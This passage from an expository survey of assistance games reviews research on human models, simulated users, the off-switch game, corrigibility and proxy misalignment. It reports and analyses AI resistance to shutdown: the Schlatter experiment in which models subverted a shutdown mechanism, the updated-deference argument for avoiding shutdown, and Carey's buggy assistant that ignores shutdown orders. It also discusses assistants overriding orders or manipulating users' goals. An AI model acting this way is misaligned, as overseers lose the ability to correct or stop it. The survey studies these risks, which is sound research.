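| Some of her real ones, plus others | No | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero in every row, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good path. The first two averages are exact opposites. If she would choose the same path from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is therefore zero when each pair of sets is as likely as the swapped pair. Leaving out some of her options still tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding options tended to make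 it underconfident.

In the last row, her choice can be the worst option in the set the robot considers. Suppose she takes a long path through lava because her only alternative has slightly more lava. If the robot compares her path only with shorter, safer ones, it infers that she prefers lava and longer paths, when she actually wants to avoid both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, since a large set is more likely to include some that are worse than what the person chose. But this doesn't help someone who had only one option. The shopper and the office worker both chose from a smaller set than the assistant assumed, and the assistant could still infer the opposite of what they want. It can be sure of the error only if the person does something it thought impossible. Otherwise it would have to ask, for instance, whether the shopper saw the other packet.

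### Systematic mistakes and false beliefs

A Boltzmann-rational person makes random mistakes, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that data from real people differ observably from data simulated with the standard models. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats her errors as random could predict her smoking very well but still infer that she wants to smoke.

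One human model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

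In their simulated town, a person who doesn't foresee this change of mind sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut store and gives in. A person who foresees the change takes a longer route that avoids the store. The method uses Bayes' rule to weigh combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, strength of discounting and randomness.

In one test, a fictional person ate donuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The method gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a model that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The method's inference therefore resembles people's, but because she was fictional, neither could be checked against a real person's preference.

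People explained a traveler's route differently depending on what they already knew about her. In one experiment, 120 people knew that she had accurate information and had seen her go to the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for her route. Another 71 people saw similar routes without this background. They more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. An assistant that has seen only a few trips should consider several of these explanations, and it may need to ask the person.

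### Changing the answers to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where they kept their model of the human and changed how people answered.

Systems that learn from comparisons usually assume that people prefer whichever stretch of behavior earned more reward. People may instead prefer the one with better decisions. Suppose one car picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, and another drives straight toward the destination but hasn't arrived yet. The first has earned more reward so far, but the second has made better decisions.

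The researchers taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game, so they knew the true reward. They then tried to move people's answers toward one model or the other.

| What they changed | People per group | Moved answers toward "more reward so far"? | Moved answers toward "better decisions"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's score under the model | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use the model | 10 | Yes | Yes |
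| Trained people in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The first method needs the true reward, so it isn't available in practice. In the third row, learning to judge decisions and then learning a new game seems to have tired people out. The questions in the last row were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random tunnels, another question moved answers significantly toward a model the researchers hadn't intended.

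When people's answers fit the assumed model of human judgment better, the reward function learned from them was usually better too, but not always. People trained to judge paths by the reward collected so far gave answers that fit that model much better, yet the reward function learned from their answers performed worse than one learned from untrained people's answers.

The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. But answers that follow one model can leave out information that another would capture. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that people who judge by reward can tell the assistant that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people who judge by decisions can tell it that buying the ticket was a mistake. The approach also works only when someone is deliberately answering questions. An assistant that learns from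 everyday behavior can't expect people to act in ways that fit its model.

### Whether behavior can separate preferences from biases

Evans and colleagues could distinguish temptation from preference because they had decided in advance which biases were possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can never distinguish the two. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that contains all her biases and turns her reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same behavior.

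This goes further than Yu and colleagues' lemma, which fixed how the person makes mistakes and found a hidden reward to fit her behavior. If the planner can be anything, every reward fits. Someone who always makes two paperclips might:

- prefer paperclips and choose well
- prefer staples and always choose the worst option
- have no preference and make paperclips out of habit

With a suitable planner, each description can match everything she does in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help.

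Choosing the simplest explanation may not lead the assistant to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the second description is about as simple as the first. The third can be simpler than the truth because it needs only a record of what she does, while a realistic description also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They prove the results about the unrealistic descriptions for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the realistic one is more complex.

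Armstrong and Mindermann answer their own problem by pointing out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes and often agree, so people must be using assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a few into the assistant. Boltzmann rationality is already one, because a positive β rules out someone who always chooses the worst option. It also rules out many real biases, so they hope for weaker assumptions that let the assistant learn more from the data. Evans and colleagues' model is a step in that direction.

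Another reply is to look at how a person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money or want to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she expects to win, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confident manner makes her expect to lose, she wants him to win. This method requires knowing what each step in her reasoning represents, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a short program.

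The objection shows that an assistant needs outside assumptions to learn a human model from behavior, but not that every such assumption is bad. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. People choose routes often and soon find out how long they take, so assuming that people choose fairly well is probably safer for routes than for smoking.

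An assistant can also cause the behavior it learns from. A system that shows someone a manipulative ad and sees her buy the product may conclude that she wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant might even expect to gain by making her pursue a different goal, if that goal is easy enough to achieve and the assistant sees a small chance that she would truly value it. The assistant's model of her therefore has to allow for the possibility that its own actions led her to act against her interests.

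### When she pictures the task differently

Sometimes the assistant understands a person's preferences and biases but not how she thinks the world works. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a plan to get to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the center. She may want to see both, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks every route includes them. The assistant plans a trip by metro, and she sees neither. If it assumes that she knows about the metro, it will wrongly conclude that she didn't mention the river and the center because she doesn't care about seeing them.

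Their method looks for *bottlenecks*, places that every route to the goal passes through in the person's picture of the task:

1. The assistant lists the pictures she might have and finds the bottlenecks in each.
2. It treats all these bottlenecks as things she might want without saying so.
3. It works out which of them it can include in a single plan. If it can include them all, it does so without asking anything.
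4. Otherwise it asks about the places it can't reach at all, and then plans any further questions so that it expects to ask as few as possible.

In simulated 4 × 4 grids, the method needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. In 8 × 8 grids, it needed about 3 instead of 12 in three of the four environments. It saved no questions in the fourth, which had few bottlenecks. But the larger grids took more than five minutes of computing to prepare.

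The experiments used only a simulated user, who always knew whether she wanted to visit a place when asked. The method also covers only what the user considers unavoidable. If the tourist thinks she will probably cross the river but knows of another route, the river isn't a bottleneck, and the assistant won't ask about it.

### Simulated users as human models

For an assistant built on a language model, its model of the human is often a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person during training. This is usually an ordinary chat model told to act like a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training with such a simulator produces assistants that help real people.

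The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the judges that scored the conversations. One simulated user was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. They then compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and in a study with 283 people. Participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns, and in each turn they chose between replies from two assistants.

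| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original assistant on WildBench | Wins against it with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55% | 51% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 60% | – |
| Role-playing model with a personality, such as impatience | 61% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 68% | 58% |

Training with the basic role-playing model made no significant difference to real people. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57% of the time in a direct comparison. On WildBench, its advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in math or coding, where success depends less on how the conversation goes.

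A developer who tested each assistant only with the role-playing model would have missed the problem, because the two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 with it. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained by role-play scored 72.9, while the other scored 82.5. Testing with a simulator not used in training is therefore a useful check, and it is much cheaper than recruiting people.

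A larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised its win rate on WildBench from 68% to 75%. Suh and colleagues think a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. Role-playing models tend to write clear, cooperative messages, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Training with these models may have an effect similar to assuming too high a β, since the assistant learns to expect clearer evidence than people give. In the Minecraft experiments, human models based on recordings of real people also produced better assistants than reward-maximizing ones.

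The results come from assistants with no more than 3 billion parameters, and the human study covered only writing. The win rate measures which reply people preferred, not how much closer that reply brought them to what they wanted.

Realistic messages still don't reveal everything a user thinks. Someone who gets a poor answer may rephrase her request without complaining. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to write a private evaluation before each reply, with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the assistant followed the instructions. The training examples used real conversations, but another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, guessed what the users had been thinking. It labeled 85% of the users' reactions as neutral, 14% as criticism and 1% as praise.

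The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with those people had given in 909 conversations about math and document writing. The correlation was 0.38 for the smallest simulator, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size prompted to role-play. For the largest, it was 0.38 compared with 0.34, which wasn't a significant difference. The simulators' ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but far from an accurate measure of what a user thinks.

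The simulator's ratings can also replace the separate judge in training, which cuts the computing needed by more than half. Before training, the assistant satisfied 28.8% of the WildBench checklist items. Training on the simulator's ratings raised this to 41.4%, compared with 41.1% when a separate judge scored the same simulator's conversations and 39.8% with a role-playing model and a judge. The differences between the training methods are small, and Naous and colleagues didn't test the assistants with people. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the gains on WildBench were larger than those with real people.

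Because the simulated user is the judge, a mistake in the human model also becomes a mistake in the reward. The private thoughts are deliberately limited to what a user could notice, such as whether the reply followed her instructions. This makes the simulator more realistic, but it also lets an assistant earn a high rating with an answer that merely looks right. Laidlaw and colleagues made the same criticism of RLHF.

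## When the assistant should leave the decision to the human

If the assistant's model of the person is wrong, she may be the only one who can see that it is about to make a mistake. It then matters whether the assistant lets her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this question to a single decision. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. It can:

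- act at once, for a value of U
- switch itself off, for a value of 0
- defer, which means telling her its plan and waiting while she either allows the action or switches the assistant off

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the assistant off when U is negative, so the expected value of deferring is E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, this expected value is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of stopping. If the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

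Suppose U, the action's value to the human, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the action when U is −20. The difference of 6 is the value of the information in her decision.

The argument works only because her decision depends on U. If a lightning strike had a 50% chance of cutting the assistant's power before it acted, waiting for the storm to pass would be worth only 0.5, so the assistant should act at once. An assistant that treats the human's decision as equally unrelated to U has no reason to leave its off switch enabled.

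### When she makes mistakes

Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, regardless of U. She allows the good action less often, which leaves 7(1 − ε), and sometimes allows the bad one, which subtracts 6ε. Deferring is then worth 7 − 13ε, which is more than the 1 from acting as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 0.46. She is therefore worth consulting even if she is wrong almost half the time.

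The margin is much smaller when the assistant is confident. If the good outcome has a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so an error rate of 2% makes acting better. Even if she never erred, deferring would gain only 0.2, so the assistant should also act if the time she would spend being consulted is worth more than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

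A fixed ε is somewhat unfair to people, who tend to be more careful when more is at stake. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, she wrongly blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time. With the original odds, deferring to her is worth 4.4. For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices:

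σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. A correction is any case where she overrules what the assistant would have done without her. The first term is what the assistant gains because her decisions depend on U. For a given pattern of decisions, this gain grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

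An assistant can be too uncertain about what a person wants. In simulations where each customer gave a noisy signal of her preference, exaggerating the assistant's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point the assistant produced less value. The loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from, because it also had to work out which one to propose.

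### An assistant that learns from her choices

The off-switch game takes the assistant's belief about what the human wants as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also model how the assistant forms that belief. The human first sends a message consisting of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The assistant infers her utility function from these choices and considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. She is *bounded-rational*, meaning she tries to choose well but can't always tell similar options apart.

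| | Assistant is certain of her utility | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is as good as any other choice | Deferring is always best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty is large enough relative to her errors |

If messages take effort, the top left cell changes too, and a certain assistant never defers even to someone who makes no mistakes.

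In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of her utility, the kind ordinary neural networks produce, never deferred. Three assistants with different approximations to the full posterior all deferred in some cases and behaved much alike. The first assistant's result follows directly from the table. It is more useful to know that a crude measure of uncertainty did almost as well as one that needed more computation.

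The way a system collects a person's choices can also make the assistant defer to her less. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human sometimes can't compare two options at all. If the system makes her pick anyway, she may pick differently next time, and the assistant will take this for carelessness and see less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer that she can't choose avoids the problem, but systems that train chat assistants on forced comparisons usually don't allow that answer.

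### Obeying orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a repeated game in which a person gives an order every round and the assistant can follow it or do something else. They prove that an assistant that acts on its mean estimate of θ never does worse, on average, than one that obeys every order, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. All of this gain, which they call the *autonomy advantage*, comes from the orders the assistant disobeys.

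Suppose θ is 0.8 in the office, and every day the human orders either 90 paperclips or 90 staples. She orders the wrong item one day in ten. An obedient assistant produces an average value of 66.6 a day for her. An assistant that has learned her preference makes paperclips every day and produces a value of 72, so it gains 5.4 a day by overriding her mistakes. If she makes more mistakes, the assistant can eventually gain more by overriding them, but it takes longer to learn what she wants from her orders.

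Now suppose she makes no mistakes. One day in ten she has thick reports to bind, and on those days a staple is worth 0.8 to her and a paperclip 0.2. Her orders look the same as before. If the assistant's model doesn't account for thick reports, it will again make paperclips every day. Obeying her would have produced 72 and overriding her produces 66.6, so overriding her now loses 5.4, whereas before it gained 5.4.

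Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the human. Assistants whose models left out some of these features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than an assistant that always obeyed. Assistants whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often, and still eventually achieved the full autonomy advantage. Including too many features in an assistant's model is therefore safer than including too few.

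A wrong estimate of how often she makes mistakes can do similar harm. Suppose the assistant starts 90% sure that θ is 0.2 rather than 0.8, and believes that she gives the wrong order 30% of the time, when she never does. She orders paperclips. The assistant raises its probability that she prefers paperclips from 10% to only 21%, so it makes staples and she loses 54. She would have to give the same order three times before it complied.

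One way to prevent this is to ignore the prior and act on the θ that makes her orders most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate). If she is Boltzmann-rational, a wrong β rescales this estimate without changing which action looks best. The assistant also obeys her first order whenever at least one θ in its model could justify it. In theory, acting on the mean estimate is better, but only if the prior and β are right.

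Milli and colleagues use this property to check whether the assistant's model is missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. If it often would not have, the person's orders must reflect something the model leaves out, and the assistant keeps obeying. In their simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

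The check would work in the office if, for example, she ordered only 40 of each because the storeroom was nearly full, since no value of θ makes that better than 90 of one kind. But it wouldn't detect the thick reports, because ordering staples is always the best choice for some θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse case, in which the assistant's software treats two different actions as one. If one is shutting down and the other is carrying on, the assistant will predict her orders perfectly, pass the check, and then ignore every order to shut down.

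### Whether deference lasts

As an assistant learns, its beliefs should become less like the example with a probability of 0.7 and more like the one with 0.99. The essay *updated deference* bases an objection on this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the essay as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

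The essay begins with an AI that considers several objectives possible and believes that people know which is right. If it sees them approaching the off switch, it concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong one. It is then willing to stop, as long as people will do reasonably well at pursuing the right one themselves. This also requires the objectives to be hard to satisfy together. If the only possible objectives were making paperclips and making staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score better on average than anything people would do, so the AI wouldn't defer.

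But the AI could stay on, learn the right objective by watching people, and then pursue it more effectively than they can. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and acts as though its objective were fixed. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it has finished learning. Making people's behavior uninformative would prevent the learning, but then the AI would have no reason to defer to them.

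Suppose the assistant in the numerical example could find out whether U is positive without consulting the human, and then decide. That would be worth 7, as much as deferring to someone who never errs. If she errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 6.35, so the assistant does better if she can't stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which her decision is the only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on what other information is available, as well as on calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

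The objection matters most if the AI ends up with the wrong objective. An example from Astral Codex Ten is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It can learn the color from people, but they can't talk it out of making paperclips because it has no uncertainty about that goal.

Carey shows that a single programming error can make an assistant ignore shutdown orders and leave the human worse off on average. In his example, an assistant can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that the assistant's code contains a sign error, which makes it value the risky path at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. With this error, it takes the risky path whatever it believes about θ and calculates no benefit from obeying an order to shut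 down. The code is faulty and θ is 1 with probability 5%, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. All other cases together contribute at most 1.9, because the human can gain no more than 2 in any of them, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

The human does better if engineers hard-code the assistant to obey shutdown orders. She can then tell it to take the safe path and shut it down if it doesn't, which earns 0.9 on average. But a faulty assistant will still avoid situations in which she can shut it down, if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working assistant stop when it should continue. A reward that exactly makes up for what the assistant expects to lose by shutting down fails if avoiding shutdown brings even a slight benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove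 it.

An assistant can also become impossible to correct even if it never disobeys. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a literal robot that built the wrong shape whichever move the person made.

Defenders of assistance games argue that an assistant defers less after learning because the human's corrections add less. The table shows when that is true in the numerical example, where the human errs 2% of the time.

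| Assistant's probability that U is +10 | Actual probability | What it does | Value to her | Value if it had done the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | Defers | 6.74 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Acts | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | Acts | 1.00 | 6.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | Defers | 9.70 | 9.70 |

The defenders assume the case in the second row, where an assistant that is 99% sure is right 99% of the time, so the human loses nothing when it stops deferring to her. This holds only if the prior includes what she wants, the model of the human is accurate, and the code computes both correctly.

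The critics assume something like the third row, where the assistant is just as sure but is wrong 30% of the time. Carey's example also assumes that the assistant gives no weight to the possibility of a sign error. An assistant that considered a sign error possible could treat a shutdown order as evidence of one, but Carey doubts that designers can anticipate every error that might matter. *Updated deference* also assumes that the AI can keep learning while it avoids shutdown, and that it plans far enough ahead to see the benefit. The essay concedes that if we could write a prior that reliably led to the right objective, we could simply let the AI pursue that objective.

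Each side is right about its own row, but an off switch is mainly meant for the case in the third row. The theorem shows that the assistant will expect to do well by deferring, but that expectation rests on its own beliefs, so the theorem offers little protection when those beliefs are wrong. The table also suggests erring toward deference, since underconfidence loses her almost nothing in the last row, while overconfidence loses her 5.74 in the third. The difference narrows if she makes more mistakes. At an error rate of 20%, underconfidence loses her 1.82 and overconfidence 3.40.

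### When each sees only part of the situation

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. An assistant might have read a contract that she hasn't, while she knows which of her clients is about to leave. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, work out when deferring is still best if both players are rational and have the same payoff:

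- If the assistant knows nothing useful that she doesn't, it can always defer without any loss.
- If she knows nothing useful that the assistant doesn't, it never needs to defer.
- If each knows something useful that the other doesn't, always deferring can be worse than sometimes acting alone.

In an example of the third case, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type, and the human knows whether her computer is old or new. Each possibility is equally likely.

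| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which type of code she is approving. Her best policy is to approve it only on a new computer, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. It loses a little when it runs old code on a new computer, but it gains more on an old one, where she would have refused.

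If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer to her without loss, because she then knows at least as much as it does. Short of that, giving either player more information or letting them exchange more messages never lowers the most they can earn together, but it can lead the assistant to defer less. In a variant with three versions of her operating system, telling her the exact version raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks about only one type of code instead of both. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

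More information can make the human worse off if she doesn't consider why the assistant is asking. The assistant could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

In all these cases, the assistant acting alone is better for the human by definition, because the two share a payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture everything she values, so a gain from avoiding shutdown may not be a real gain for her. Their results also cover only a single decision and don't account for the demand on her attention.

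### Ranking deference above the task

If deference doesn't reliably follow from uncertainty, a designer can make it part of the objective, but a fixed bonus for deferring isn't enough. A 15-point bonus for obeying a shutdown order won't stop an assistant that would gain 20 points by finishing the task instead. Some evidence suggests that current methods leave such conflicts unresolved. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages.

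Benavoli and colleagues propose *lexicographic* preferences, which work like alphabetical order. The assistant first compares two options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only if they tie. No task reward, however large, can then justify disobeying. The preference has to depend on what the human says, because an assistant that always preferred being off would try to bring about its own shutdown.

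Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the ranking to five goals:

1. Wait for the human's approval instead of acting alone or switching off.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The task reward has an upper limit, so finite weights can keep it from outweighing the higher-priority goals. Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, the best policy under these weights always waits for approval, whatever each player knows and however many mistakes the human makes.

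That protects her from an overconfident assistant, but it also makes the assistant defer when it shouldn't. If the action is good with probability 0.99 and she decides at random, deferring is worth 4.85 and acting is worth 9.70, but the assistant still defers. The self-driving car would wait for the toddler's approval. The assistant would also ask about every step, however trivial, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Carey had raised the same objection to an assistant that defers whenever it is indifferent between shutting down and continuing.

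Nayebi proves that an assistant can accept every correction and still leave the human worse off on average, or resist correction and still benefit her. To guarantee that she benefits from the ranking, he assumes that she stops the assistant whenever she should expect its action to be worse than stopping, and that stopping does no harm on average.

In practice, the assistant would have to learn how to measure each goal. For a single decision, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the errors in the learned goals and in the assistant's planning. This partly meets Carey's demand, because safety depends on measuring deference and the other safety goals well, not on knowing everything the human values. But the measures are learned, so they aren't the small, verified module that Carey wanted.

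The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It holds only if the margin protecting each safety goal exceeds the most the assistant could later gain across all five goals combined. By the paper's definitions, this is possible only if the assistant values the next step less than a ninth as much as the current one, which rules out most planning. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an assistant that someone has tampered with will ever violate these goals, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

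## When part of what the human values is missing from the objective

Suppose the person in the office lives next door and wants quiet at night, which no value of θ represents. An assistant that knew θ exactly would still run the machines all night if that made more of the item she prefers. It wouldn't ask her about the noise, because its model only allows for answers about paperclips and staples. A missing feature can also make an assistant disobey orders, as Milli and colleagues found. Even if nobody gives an order, she can lose a great deal, depending on how much the assistant sacrifices what its objective leaves out to get more of what it includes.

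### A proxy that names only some of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, and the human is better off when any of them rises. The attributes share a limited resource, so they can't all be high at once. Each also has a minimum level. The assistant gets a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

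Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of their levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The best outcome is a level of 5 for each attribute, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the minimum levels are zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

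| Attributes in the proxy | Final level of each | Final level of the others | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | – | 20 |

Whether the system does harm depends on where it starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that it begins with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. If revenue starts at 2, engagement at 4, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, optimising the proxy lowers the total from 18 to 14.1. If all four start at 3, it raises the total from 12 to 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

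The paper's first theorem explains the zeros in the table. If the assistant settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise the assistant could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Ending at the minimum needn't be a disaster if that minimum is tolerable.

The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. In the office, let x be output and y be quiet, with x + y at most 100. Output is worth 10√x to her, because each extra item matters less than the last, and quiet is worth y. The best outcome is x = 25 and y = 75, for a value of 125. An assistant that maximizes only output reduces quiet to its minimum:

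| Minimum level of quiet | Final output | Value to her | Value if output were worth x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −300 | 400 | −100 | 100 |
| −800 | 900 | −500 | 100 |

The theorem applies when, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any u and any proxy that leaves something out, her utility ends up at or below u if a missing attribute has a low enough minimum. The third column shows this. In the last column, output is always worth as much as the quiet it uses up, so the states worth 100 extend without limit. The set of states worth at least 100 therefore isn't compact, and she never loses anything.

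Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is also necessary for this guarantee. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the amount of the resource this uses. Compactness follows if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, and raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource per unit. These conditions are fairly ordinary, since an extra unit of most things is worth less to us the more we already have.

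The result also assumes that the assistant never stops and that nobody changes its proxy. A proxy can be useful if the assistant does stop. For example, if the office starts with no output and a quiet level of 100, she is better off than at the start while output is between 0 and 100, and worse off once the assistant pushes it past 100.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can include everything a person cares about and still fail to distinguish what she wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

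A mistake of this kind can be small and still ruin the outcome. In their main example, an agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time waiting, which earns 0. At each step, it has a small probability ε of reaching a preparation state, which earns −1. From there it can stay, or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward M and sends it back to waiting. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the calculation goes as follows:

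1. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps waiting, one preparing and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.
2. An agent that stays in preparation earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.
3. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives preparation M/20, or 5, because preparation leads to the goal.
4. By this measure, staying in preparation earns 5 per step. Moving on earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step.
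5. The agent therefore stays in preparation forever, and its true average is −1.

Making the goal more valuable doesn't help, because the mistaken reward grows with M. Staying looks better whenever ε is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. Let the value of a state be the future reward it leads to, measured relative to the average. Suppose the proxy mixes the true reward with this value:

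proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

In this formula, β is the size of the mistake, not the consistency of a person's choices. For any β above zero, the agent gets the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With β = 0.1, M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are enough.

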